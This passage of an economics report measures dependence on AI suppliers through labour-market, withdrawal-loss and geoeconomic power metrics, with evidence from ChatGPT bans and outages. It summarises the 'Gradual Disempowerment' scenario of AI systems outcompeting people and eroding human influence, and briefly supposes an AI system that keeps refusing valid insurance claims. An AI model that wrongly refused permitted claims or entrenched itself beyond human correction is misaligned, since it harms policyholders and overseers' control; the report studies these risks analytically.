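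Mass layoffs can be used to measure dependence more directly, because they force people to take up their outside options. Caldwell and Danieli followed 13,404 workers from 581 layoffs and compared people who had lost their jobs at the same workplace. The index, computed before the layoff, predicted who would lose most. A year later, workers with an index one unit higher had recovered an extra 10 per cent of their old earnings.

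The index counts a job only if similar people take it. A surgeon could work as a plumber, but surgeons don't, so plumbing adds nothing to a surgeon's index. The index sensibly leaves out substitutes that people would refuse to use, but like the HHI, it also leaves out those they would use only in an emergency, such as the human handlers in the claims example.

A low index doesn't always mean low pay. Doctors and pilots have few alternatives because their training is specific, yet they earn a lot. The index is best for comparing people whose work is worth about the same.

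### Excluding an employer's own vacancies

The German data did not show which workplaces belonged to the same firm, so two branches of one company could count as alternatives to each other. Jarosch, Nimczik and Sorkin (2021) built a model around this problem in *Granular Search, Market Structure, and Wages*. In standard models of wage bargaining, a worker's outside option includes every job they might find later, even another one at the same company. A company with 60 per cent of all vacancies would then compete mostly with itself. In practice, workers cannot get a rise by threatening to quit and reapply to the same employer.

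In the model, people looking for work come across vacancies at random, so they meet large employers more often. If a worker and an employer fail to agree on a wage and the worker later applies for another of that employer's vacancies, the employer hires someone else if there are other applicants, at no cost to itself. The worker can therefore count only on offers from other employers, which are scarcer when the employer is large. In equilibrium everyone reaches an agreement, so the employer never carries out the threat, but the threat lets it pay less.

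Jarosch and colleagues offer some evidence that employers remember past workers and applicants. Of the 200 online job applications they looked at, over half included a question about whether the applicant had worked for the company before, and nearly 10 per cent included one about earlier applications.

The model produces a concentration index very close to the HHI, because the sum of squared shares is also the probability that two offers in a row come from the same employer. Using Austrian data, Jarosch and colleagues find in the published version that this kind of power lowers wages by about 2.6 per cent, or 1,500 euros a year for each worker. The 2021 draft simulates a merger of the two largest employers in every local labour market. Wages fall by 7 per cent at the merged firms and by about 3 per cent at all the others, because their workers also lose an alternative employer.

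### When many copies of one AI system are hiring

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that businesses may hand more of their hiring decisions to AI. If they do, a worker may deal with dozens of companies but only one or two AI models. The following adaptation is this report's own, because Jarosch and colleagues did not consider AI.

Suppose some claims in the example require a person to inspect the damage, and the AI systems hire freelance inspectors to do it. Each day, 60 copies of A, 30 of B and 10 of C need an inspector. An inspector receives one offer a day from a randomly chosen copy. After refusing an offer from a copy of A, the inspector has to wait for one from a different buyer. How long that takes depends on which copies count as the same buyer.

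| Copies that act as one buyer | Offers that still come from another buyer | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1 day |
| All copies of A | 40% | 2.5 days |
| All copies of A and B | 10% | 10 days |
| All copies of A, B and C | 0% | No other buyer |

If the inspector loses $100 for each day without work, refusing A costs the inspector $150 more when A's copies act as one buyer than when they act independently. A count of employers would be the same in both cases, because the same insurers are hiring the same number of people.

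Whether copies of an AI system act as one buyer is an empirical question. They might share a record of refusals, as the branches of a company can. They could also behave alike without communicating, because identical copies may judge an inspector's work history in the same way. An inspector who refuses $15 from one copy would then probably be offered $15 by the next. Employers in the Austrian model have to remember who turned them down, but copies of one AI system might not need to.

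However, copies that work for different insurers have different goals. Each insurer loses money if nobody inspects its roofs, so it may instruct its copy to pay more rather than go without. Treating all copies of A as one buyer therefore gives an upper limit on the inspectors' dependence. An analyst could refine this estimate by sending the same applications to copies at different insurers and comparing the offers. If the offers vary at least as much as offers from unrelated employers, the copies are real alternatives.

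Jarosch and colleagues also computed how often people who change jobs twice return to their earlier employer, a measure that would be easy to adapt to AI. The equivalent is how often the same model makes the hiring decision for two of a person's jobs in a row. For the inspectors, that rate would be 46 per cent counting by model but only 1 per cent counting by copy.

AI-run buyers could also make the markdown formula unreliable, because it assumes that an employer pays everyone the same wage. Software can make each person a separate offer and learn from what they accept. Suppose every inspection is worth $25 to the buyer. It could pay $12 to an inspector whose next best offer is $11, and $24 to another whose next best offer is $23. The markdowns would be 1.08 and 0.04, and no single elasticity would describe both. The buyer would also have no reason to hire fewer people than under competition,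 so employment figures would not reveal its market power. Measures based on each person's outside option are then more useful than an average elasticity.

None of this shows who benefits. If an insurer sets the budget and keeps the savings, the inspectors depend on the insurer, which uses the AI system to bargain with them. They depend on the system in a stronger sense only if it chooses the terms and the insurer could not easily overrule or replace it.

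### How much AI-run production needs people

Employers also depend on workers, so workers' bargaining power comes from what an employer would lose if they left. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that this loss depends on whether AI augments people or replaces them. A bulldozer makes its driver more valuable and its owner still needs a driver, but the owner could do without one if a machine did the whole job. Brynjolfsson adds that knowledge in people's heads gives them a say in decisions as well as an income, because nobody else can own it. Once a company has that knowledge in software, it can own and copy the knowledge and do without the person.

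This change would not show up in the markdown. Suppose an AI system can now do the work of the worker who adds $25 an hour and earns $20, and it costs $12 an hour. The worker's time is then worth at most $12 an hour to the employer, because that is what the substitute would cost. If the labour supply elasticity is still 4, the wage falls to $9.60. The markdown is (12 − 9.60)/9.60 = 0.25, as before. But the worker's pay has fallen by more than half, and each lost hour of work now costs the employer $2.40 rather than $5.

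To measure how much production depends on people, an analyst has to estimate how easily employers can replace workers and how much output they would lose in the meantime. Standard monopsony measures don't provide this, because they measure how easily workers can replace an employer.

### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from wages to society as a whole, arguing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems cannot run without people. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but much of their influence comes from being needed. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Shops sell what people want because people have money to spend, which they have mostly because somebody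 needs their work.

The paper then describes what might happen if AI did most of that work better and more cheaply. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not. People would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make AI even harder to do without. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, so people would find it harder to use one part of society to correct another. All of this could happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or trying to seize power.

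In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay well off, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but have less and less influence over the economy. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities. The researchers think the loss of influence could be permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

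The history of automation is a reason for doubt. Brynjolfsson notes that 60 per cent of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and that median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may be able to do the complex ones too. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether there will still be valuable work in which AI is a poor substitute for people.

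If such work does remain, labour's share of GDP could be a misleading guide to people's influence. A cheap input can be indispensable, as some of the materials in chips are. If the law required a person to sign off every insurance claim, a few hundred people could halt the industry by refusing, even if their pay was a tiny part of its costs. But this would mostly protect the signers, and only until the law changed.

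The step from lost wages to lost political power is probably the most uncertain. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political influence, because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voting and property rights last because states still need most of their citizens. Oil-rich states are a rough comparison, since their governments can fund themselves from something other than their citizens' work. Many are not democracies, but Norway is, and it was one before it found oil. Existing institutions may therefore matter as much as the source of a government's money.

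### Evidence from wages

If AI were already making workers much easier to replace, this should eventually affect their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for such effects in Denmark. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed to AI chatbots, including software development, journalism and accounting. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the tools appeared.

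Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, chatbot use had made no measurable difference to average earnings or hours, even among people who used chatbots daily. The estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. Chatbots had a larger effect on the work itself. About 17 per cent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced, and 85 per cent of users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. This looks more like chatbots augmenting workers than replacing them.

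Comparing the pay of chatbot users and non-users can miss a loss of bargaining power that affects a whole occupation. If employers can replace an accountant with AI, they can offer less to every accountant, including those who have never used a chatbot. Pay would then fall for both groups, and the difference between them would stay at zero. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of young workers had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark, as other researchers had found in the United States. The decline was no steeper at workplaces that had adopted chatbots, which counts against the simplest explanation, that those employers were replacing their junior staff. This result doesn't rule out a change that affected whole occupations at once.

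The Danish records also end in December 2024, so they cover chatbots that helped people with parts of their jobs, not the more capable systems released since. Wages may be slow to reflect a loss of bargaining power. An employer that could replace half its staff might keep paying them the same while contracts last or managers learn to trust the new system. The staff would already have lost much of their bargaining power but would not find out until they next asked for a rise.

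## Withdrawal measures: what users lose when a supplier is cut off

People can lose their alternatives to a supplier without noticing, because nothing changes until they need them. Withdrawal measures estimate in advance what users would lose if the supplier stopped serving them, after they had switched to the best alternatives available. The drawback is that analysts usually have to estimate this loss without having observed a withdrawal.

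### Why a small price rise says little about a total loss

If system A raises its price from $1.00 to $1.01, the insurers move 100 claims to B and C and pay an extra cent on each of the other 500. The rise costs them $5 a day, but they can learn almost nothing from it about what they would lose without A. The $600 a day they pay A shows only that its work is worth at least that much to them. A household that pays $2 a day for water, for example, would lose far more than that without it.

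The same problem arises for whole economies. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, give the example of integrated circuits, a market worth about $500 billion. If making chips becomes 5 per cent less productive and everyone has time to adjust, the cost is about 5 per cent of existing spending on chips, or $25 billion. But if 5 per cent of chips suddenly fail to arrive and nobody can replace them, 5 per cent of all the goods that need chips go unmade. The total value of goods that need chips is around $5 trillion, so the loss is about $250 billion. It would be smaller if some manufacturers had several suppliers or could make the same product without the missing chips.

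Elliott and Jackson also quote the economist Larry Summers, who imagined some of his colleagues arguing that because electricity is only 4 per cent of the economy, losing 80 per cent of it could not reduce output by more than 3 per cent. An insurer that spends 1 per cent of its budget on AI could make the same mistake by assuming that losing AI would do similarly little damage.

How much users lose depends on how long they have to adjust. According to research that Elliott and Jackson cite, manufacturers could hardly replace a missing supplier's parts within three months but had some success within a year.

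### Pivotal suppliers

Electricity regulators have a simple test for this kind of power. Electricity is expensive to store, and most households don't respond to its wholesale price from hour to hour. When other power stations are running at full capacity, even a fairly small generator can therefore demand a very high price. A supplier is pivotal if the others could not meet total demand without it. The residual supply index expresses this as a number:

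residual supply index = capacity of all other suppliers / total demand

A supplier with an index below 1 is pivotal. In the claims example, demand is 1,000 claims a day, and the systems can handle 700, 350 and 150.

| System | Market share | Index counting AI systems only | Index counting people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 30% | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| C | 10% | 1.05 | 1.25 |

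AI system B is pivotal even though it has only 30 per cent of the market, because A and C together can handle only 850 claims. If A could handle 900 claims instead of 700, B's index would rise to 1.05 and B would no longer be pivotal. The market shares, and therefore the HHI, would stay the same.

The result also changes with daily demand. If a storm raised demand to 1,100 claims, C's index among the AI systems would fall to 0.95, making a supplier with a tenth of the market pivotal. An analyst should therefore calculate the index for the busiest days as well as for an average one. It is also easy to calculate for suppliers that might fail together. If B and C shared a data centre, the remaining system could handle 700 claims, so the index for the pair would be 0.70.

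Counting the 200 claims that people could handle raises B's index to 1.05, so whether B is pivotal depends on whether human work counts as a substitute. It should count if we want to know whether the claims would get handled. But the index counts a person who charges $10 the same as a system that charges $1, so it doesn't show how much the switch would cost.

### The loss in the claims example

To find that cost, we can trace what happens to A's 600 claims when A withdraws and each goes to its next best option. B and C take 50 each at the old price of $1, so those 100 claims cost the insurers nothing extra. People handle 200 at $10 each, which is $9 more per claim, or $1,800 in total. Each of the 300 claims left unhandled does $50 of harm but saves the $1 fee, for a net loss of $49 per claim, or $14,700 in total. The withdrawal loss is therefore $16,500 a day.

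| What withdraws | Claims moved to other AI systems | Claims moved to people | Claims left unhandled | Daily loss | Daily loss if no people are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 300 | $16,500 | $24,500 |
| B | 150 | 150 | 0 | $1,350 | $7,350 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| A and B | 50 | 200 | 650 | $33,650 | $41,650 |
| All three | 0 | 200 | 800 | $41,000 | $49,000 |

A has twice B's market share, but losing A costs about twelve times as much as losing B. Losing both together costs $33,650, nearly twice the sum of their separate losses, because each is part of the other's backup. Adding up the figures for single systems therefore understates how much the insurers depend on AI as a whole. Measuring that dependence requires removing all three systems at once, which costs $41,000 a day. C's score of zero means only that the insurers can do without C while A and B are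 working.

These losses are for the whole industry. Suppose one insurer sends A 60 claims a day. If A dropped only that insurer, B and C could take all 60 claims and the insurer would lose nothing. If A dropped everyone, the insurer would compete with A's other customers for that spare capacity, and its share of the loss would be $1,650 a day. Ten such insurers could each truthfully report that losing A would cost them nothing, even though they would lose a total of $16,500 a day if A dropped everyone. A firm that has practised moving to another AI provider has therefore shown only that it can move when other customers aren't moving at the same time.

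The calculation also assumes that B, C and the human handlers keep their old prices. With 300 claims unhandled, they could all charge nearly $50 per claim. The insurers' daily costs, including the harm from unhandled claims, would then rise from $1,000 to almost $50,000, so their loss would be about $49,000 rather than $16,500. The extra $32,500 is a gain to the remaining suppliers, so it would not count as a loss to society, but the insurers would still pay it.

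Insurers can use these figures to decide how much backup to buy. Keeping human claims handlers on call reduces the loss from A's withdrawal by $8,000 a day. If this costs the industry $200 a day, it pays for itself if A is down for more than one day in 40. A single insurer has less reason to pay, since its competitors might use the same handlers in an emergency.

### The value of one hospital in a network

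Health economists developed a withdrawal measure for American hospitals. Health insurers sell access to a network of hospitals, and people choose their insurance before they know whether they will need heart surgery or treatment for a broken wrist. *Competition and market power in option demand markets* (Capps, Dranove and Satterthwaite, 2003) measures a hospital's market power by how much its inclusion in the network adds to the benefit that people can expect before they fall ill.

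The logit model, a standard statistical model of choice, gives this value a simple form. Suppose hospital j is worth vⱼ to a typical patient, plus a random amount that differs between patients. The share of patients who choose hospital h is then

s = exp(vₕ) / Σ exp(vⱼ)

and the expected benefit of choosing the best hospital in the network is, apart from a constant, ln Σ exp(vⱼ). Removing hospital h reduces the sum inside the logarithm to a fraction 1 − s of what it was. The expected benefit therefore falls by

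value of keeping h = ln(1/(1 − s))

The value is 0.11 for a hospital with 10 per cent of patients, 0.69 for one with 50 per cent and 2.30 for one with 90 per cent. It rises increasingly fast because the larger a hospital's share, the less its patients like the alternatives. Dividing the value by patients' sensitivity to price converts it into money.

An analyst should calculate the value separately for each type of patient. If a hospital attracts half the patients of every type, the average value is 0.69. If it attracts 90 per cent of one half of the population and 10 per cent of the other, its overall share is still 50 per cent, but the average value is 1.20. The overall share hides this difference, just as A's average elasticity hides its captive insurers.

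The formula also shows why hospitals might want to merge. Two hospitals with 30 per cent each are worth 0.36 apiece when an insurer can drop one and keep the other. If they merge and the insurer must keep or drop both, the pair is worth 0.92, more than the two separate values combined. Capps and colleagues tested their measure on insurers' purchases of hospital services in San Diego and used it to analyse mergers there. Dafny (2014) notes in *Price Effects of Hospital Mergers When the Hospitals are in Different Markets* that early studies of this kind mostly concerned hospitals in the same area.

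*The price effects of cross-market mergers* criticises the assumption that hospitals gain bargaining power from a merger only if they compete for the same patients. An employer with staff in two cities might accept an insurance network with a gap in one city but not in both. Similarly, an insurer that gets its claims system, email assistant and fraud checks from one AI company might cope with losing any one of them but not all three at once. An analyst should therefore estimate the effect of losing everything the company supplies, as well as the effect of losing each product separately.

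As adapted for this report, the measure would suit a company that offers its staff a menu of AI models, since staff don't know in advance which model they will want for next month's tasks. An analyst could use ordinary usage shares to estimate the value of keeping each model on the menu. A model that staff rarely use could still be highly valuable to the few who need it.

However, the basic logit model assumes that when one option disappears, its users spread across the others in proportion to their popularity. That seems wrong for AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its users mostly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it appeared, so if one of these models were withdrawn, its users would probably move to the other and lose little. The formula also leaves out capacity. It gives A, B and C values of 0.92, 0.36 and 0.11, which makes B seem 39 per cent as important as A, and C 11 per cent. In the claims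 example, the true loss from withdrawing B is only 8 per cent of the loss from withdrawing A, and withdrawing C causes no loss.

### Inside and outside options between countries

Economists who study power between countries have gone furthest in measuring the losses from a cut-off. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) define power much as Emerson did, as the ability to get another party to do something against its wishes. Besides charging a high price, a powerful country may demand that a foreign bank stop lending to a rival or that a foreign government change its policy.

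The target compares its outside option with its inside option, what it gets by accepting the demand and keeping its access to the powerful country's goods. The difference, the withdrawal loss, limits what the powerful country can demand, just as it limited the baker's price. In the claims example, A could demand up to $16,500 a day on top of its usual fees if the insurers had to accept or refuse together. It could take this as money, policyholders' data or control over decisions, as long as the insurers' total loss stayed within that figure.

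Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, use trade data to measure power between countries. They define country n's dependence on country i as

dependence of n on i = Σ (imports from i in sector k / n's total imports) / θₖ

The sum covers all sectors, k. The trade elasticity, θₖ, is higher in sectors where buyers can easily switch between countries, so dividing by it gives more weight to goods that are hard to replace. Country i's power over n is n's dependence on i minus i's dependence on n.

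Suppose country n gets 10 per cent of its imports from country i in a sector with an elasticity of 2, and another 10 per cent from i in a sector with an elasticity of 8. Country n's dependence on i is 0.10/2 + 0.10/8, or 0.0625. If i gets 10 per cent of its imports from n, all in a sector with an elasticity of 4, i's dependence on n is 0.025. Country i's power over n is the difference, 0.0375.

Liu and Yang combined trade records for 2001 to 2021 with a database of 19 million diplomatic events, ranging from offers to negotiate to military threats. When power between two countries became more unequal by one standard deviation, the number of these events rose by 38 per cent the following year, or by 19 per cent relative to the median pair. They also studied close elections that changed a country's government and its foreign relations. When relations worsened, other countries gained power over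 that country, mainly by importing less from it. In Emerson's terms, they reduced their dependence by finding other sources. These results suggest that the measure captures something governments care about, but they don't show that it predicts the losses from a cut-off.

The formula is a simplification that works only for small shares. It treats a country that supplies 90 per cent of a good as nine times as important as one that supplies 10 per cent. In the model behind the formula, with an elasticity of 4 and all spending on that one good, the exact loss from cutting off the larger supplier is about 60 times the loss from cutting off the smaller one. Liu and Yang argue that the simplification causes little error because most foreign suppliers have small shares. The error would be considerable in a market where one AI system had a 60 per cent share.

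### Why power climbs steeply near full control

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use a formula that stays accurate for large shares. They define a country's power over a target as the logarithm of the target's profits at its inside option minus the logarithm of its profits at its outside option. The main component is the effect of a cut-off on the effective price of imports, which takes into account that the remaining suppliers are imperfect substitutes. If the powerful country controls a share ω of the target's imports in a sector, the effective price is multiplied by

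(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between suppliers. Clayton and colleagues use 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and 6 for other goods and services.

| Share of imports the powerful country controls | Effective price of imported finance after a cut-off | Effective price of other imports after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times as high | 1.1 times as high |
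| 80% | 7.9 times as high | 1.4 times as high |
| 90% | 19 times as high | 1.6 times as high |
| 99% | 366 times as high | 2.5 times as high |

The logarithm of this multiplier is ln(1/(1 − ω)) divided by σ − 1. The numerator is the hospital formula, and dividing by σ − 1 corrects for how easily buyers can substitute. For small shares, the result is close to ω/(σ − 1), the expression Liu and Yang use.

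The effect on the whole economy also depends on how much the target spends on the sector and how well domestic suppliers can fill the gap. Clayton and colleagues applied the full formula to 2019 data and found that China's power came almost entirely from goods. Finance was an important source of power for the United States, especially when its allies joined the threat. The United States and its allies together controlled more than 80 or 90 per cent of many countries' imported financial services.

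A small rival can therefore greatly reduce a dominant supplier's power. The American coalition would lose about a third of its financial power over a country, by the full formula, if its share of that country's imported finance fell from 90 to 80 per cent. A fall from 50 to 40 per cent would reduce its power by only about a quarter of that amount. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a country can gain much of the security it wants by developing one modest alternative in each sector where a single supplier is dominant, rather than by giving up foreign trade generally.

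This conclusion needs care when applied to AI, because the formula assumes that the target is small enough to switch without raising the remaining suppliers' prices. That would be reasonable if one insurer left A, but not if all of them did. A small rival with spare capacity could serve the first users to switch but would have to expand to serve the rest.

A dominant supplier may also try to keep such rivals small. In the model, a powerful country may subsidise its exports so that others don't develop their own industries. Cutting System A's price to $0.60 had a similar effect, because the insurers stopped keeping human handlers on call. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) adds that a country gains power by linking threats, so that a target that refuses one demand loses several kinds of trade at once.

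### Comparing both sides' losses

Suppliers also depend on their users, so studies of power between countries compare the losses on both sides. Users may not believe that a supplier will withdraw if withdrawing would hurt it more than them. Elliott and Jackson measure power by the damage a country can do to another for each unit of damage to itself. If A withdrew, it would lose its margin of $120 a day, while the insurers would lose $16,500, about 138 times as much.

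In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) ran 3,160 simulations, one for each pair among 80 economies. They used a table of who bought what from whom in 2022, divided into 50 industries. Each simulation stops trade between the pair in both directions, except for 10 per cent that evades the ban. Buyers and sellers then turn to the partners they already have in other countries, but 30 per cent of the displaced trade is not replaced. A factory that is short of one input produces less even if it has plenty of the others, so its customers run short as well. Prices stay fixed because the simulation covers only the short run.

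Each country's loss, γ, is the fall in its economic activity as a share of the original level. The asymmetry between countries 1 and 2 is

H = (γ₁ − γ₂)/(γ₁ + γ₂)

It is 0 when both lose the same share and close to 1 when nearly all the damage falls on country 1.

| Country that loses more | Country that loses less | Larger loss | Smaller loss | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | China | 11.5% | 0.4% | 0.93 |
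| Mexico | United States | 10.9% | 0.6% | 0.89 |
| Canada | United States | 9.3% | 1.0% | 0.80 |
| China | United States | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.42 |
| France | Germany | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.20 |

In the median pair, one country loses 4.4 times as large a share of its activity as the other. Only one pair in seven is close to balanced. The United States is the stronger side in all 79 of its relationships and China in 78. A trade surplus is a poor predictor of which side is stronger, since the country with the surplus is the stronger side in only 54 per cent of pairs.

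The simulations are better at identifying which country is more dependent than at estimating how much either would lose. The estimated losses rise almost in proportion to the share of trade that finds no replacement, and the 30 per cent figure is an assumption. But changing that figure affects both countries in much the same way, so it largely cancels out of the asymmetry. When Bhattathiripad and Veetil varied their assumptions, the stronger side stayed the same in at least 99 per cent of pairs. Such an assumption would not cancel out of an estimate of how badly users would suffer without an AI system, because that estimate depends on the size of the loss itself.

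As a test, Bhattathiripad and Veetil collected 36 cases between 1998 and 2022 in which one government or group of governments started restricting trade with another. The stronger side started the restrictions in 32 of them. This fits the idea that governments threaten those who depend on them. But the larger economy is the stronger side in 94 per cent of all pairs, so comparing the sizes of the economies might have predicted the cases nearly as well.

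Size matters so much because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy. In the median pair of countries, one economy is about five times the size of the other, but their dollar losses differ by a factor of only 1.3. What two countries trade matters more when their economies are similar in size. Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, but its factories need the fuel and ores that make up most of what it buys from Australia. A break in trade would reduce Korea's economic activity by about 1.2 per cent and Australia's by about 0.8 per cent.

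Measuring losses as shares of income instead of in dollars can reverse the result for an AI system. In dollars, the asymmetry in the claims example is 0.99, with nearly all the damage falling on the insurers. But suppose the insurers take in $1 million a day in premiums and A has no other customers. The insurers would lose 1.65 per cent of their income, while A would lose all of its revenue. Measured in shares, the asymmetry is 0.97 in the other direction, and A seems to be the dependent side.

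Liu and Yang suggest choosing between dollars and shares according to what the stronger side demands. Dollars make sense if the stronger side wants a fixed payment, and shares make sense if a large target would lose more by giving in than a small one. It also matters whether A could survive the withdrawal. If A had no other customers, it could not keep up a threat for long. A large AI company that serves many industries could lose the insurers' business with little harm, so the insurers would be the dependent side by either measure.

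This comparison helps predict who would win a dispute, but it is less relevant to people's safety. If A stopped working because of a fault, the insurers would lose $16,500 a day whatever A lost. Whether an AI system could deliberately threaten to withdraw is a separate question.

### Human power with and without an AI system

Money is a poor measure of some of what people would lose. A blind person who uses an AI system to read letters may pay nothing for it and have no obvious way to price the privacy of not having to ask a neighbour. Heitzig and Potham's metric of human power can also describe such losses, because it depends on what people could achieve rather than what they would pay.

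The metric treats a goal as any condition a person might want to bring about, such as having the roof repaired by Friday. Each goal, g, gets a score C(g) between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the person attains it, reduced if it takes a long time. The person's power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

The sum covers all the goals the person might have, not only those they have now. Someone who could attain any of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Squaring the scores gives more weight to reliable options, so two certain goals are worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50 per cent chance each are worth 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham derive the general form from a list of principles, one of which is that adding an unattainable goal should make no difference. These principles allow any exponent above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 as a natural choice.

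Unlike the empowerment measure, the metric can allow for people's limitations. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) model people as acting partly out of habit and partly by imperfect reasoning, so an option that nobody would think of using adds little to a person's power.

To combine people, the newer version uses the formula

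P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum covers everyone affected, and ξ sets how much weight goes to those with the least power. If ξ is 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the score falls to 0.91, although the average is still 3 bits. The formula would therefore give most weight to the users with the fewest alternatives.

Heitzig and Potham designed the metric as an objective for AI systems, which would try to increase human power. They did not use it to measure dependence. The following version is constructed here:

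withdrawal loss in bits = I with the AI system − I without it

This measure has the same form as Clayton and colleagues', with attainable goals in place of profits. Suppose an AI system lets someone attain any one of eight goals for certain, so their power is 3 bits. Without the system, they could attain two of the goals for certain and two others half the time. Their power would be log₂(2 + 2 × 0.25), or 1.3 bits, a loss of 1.7 bits. After relying on the system for some years, they may have forgotten so much that they can attain only one of the goals without it. Losing the system would then reduce their power to zero, a loss of 3 bits, although their power with it has not changed.

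"Without the system" has to mean that it disappears now, not that it never existed. If this person had never used it, they might have learned to attain four of the goals for certain, which would give them 2 bits of power. Compared with that case, the system has added only 1 bit, but losing it today would take away 3. The other 2 bits are abilities they never developed or have since lost. An analyst who compared users with people who had never adopted the system would measure its benefit and could badly underestimate dependence.

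To compute the loss, an analyst needs a model of how people's actions change their situation with and without the system, including what their friends and employers could do to help. The model must specify whether the system disappears for one person or for everyone. It must also predict how people would behave after losing the system, which may be hard to infer from data on how they behave now. An analyst could perhaps build such a model for one insurer's claims department, but modeling a whole economy would be far harder.

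The list of goals is a more basic problem. The metric gives every goal the same weight, so choosing a typeface counts as much as getting insulin. Splitting "cook dinner" into ten dishes would also make cooking count for more. Weighting the goals by how much people care about them would help, but the analyst would then need the kind of exchange rates that caused trouble when extending the Lerner index to data and decisions. Money would be a simpler measure for losses that people can readily price.

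The withdrawal loss also depends on how the AI system behaves. If a system keeps refusing a policyholder's valid claims, that person might do better without it, and the loss would be negative. A running system can also harm its users more than its withdrawal would. If A decided all 600 of its claims wrongly for a day before anyone noticed, the harm would be $30,000, nearly twice the cost of A not working at all.

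## Evidence from bans, outages and experiments that took AI away

To calculate a withdrawal loss, an analyst needs to know what users would do without the system, how much they would get done and how long they would take to adjust. The claims example assumes all three. For real AI systems, the best evidence comes from occasions when a government banned a system, a fault shut it down or researchers asked people to stop using it.

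### How much output falls

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned four weeks later. Two groups of researchers used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together, and reached opposite conclusions about beginners. Both compared the change in Italians' activity with the change in other European countries, so that anything affecting all the countries equally would cancel out.

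Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. In the first two working days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, less experienced Italian programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on a given day. Experienced programmers' total output did not change measurably, although they resolved fewer reported problems over a slightly longer period. Before the ban, ChatGPT's code may often have failed to run, and beginners may have spent more time repairing it than it saved them.

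*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, counting new projects, changes to code and requests to add code to a project. The Italians' total fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban. It fell by 15.2 per cent among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, and did not change significantly among more experienced users.

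Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to judge the effect on software development, which goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. But they estimate a fall of about 8 per cent in the first week of the ban, so the length of the study cannot fully explain why the two groups' results differ. The groups also used different comparison countries and measures of output. It is still unclear whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt beginners in 2023.

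The ban seems to have reduced the output of financial analysts too. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts relative to foreign analysts covering the same firms. Software that detects AI-written text indicated that the Italians had also used less AI, which is evidence that the ban changed their behavior.

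ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so few people can have built their work around it. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all customers' access to a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had used only other models, mainly Claude Opus 4.8.

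Most of the Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. The share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than when it was not (95 per cent confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). The programmers opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension and 4.8 a day before Fable 5 came out.

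Losing Fable 5 therefore looks like losing system C, whose customers can all move elsewhere without losing anything. But the main substitute came from the same company, so the result is weak evidence about dependence on Anthropic and even weaker evidence about dependence on AI. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days before the suspension. Acceptance is also a weak test of quality, because in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the programmers had accepted 95 per cent of their own. Opus 4.8 might have produced worse code, or taken more of their time, without changing the acceptance rate.

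### When less activity is not a loss

ChatGPT outages are shorter than bans but happen more often. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading fell during outages, especially in the shares of companies with recent news. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, estimates the fall at about 6 per cent on the New York Stock Exchange, across eight major outages between February and August 2023.

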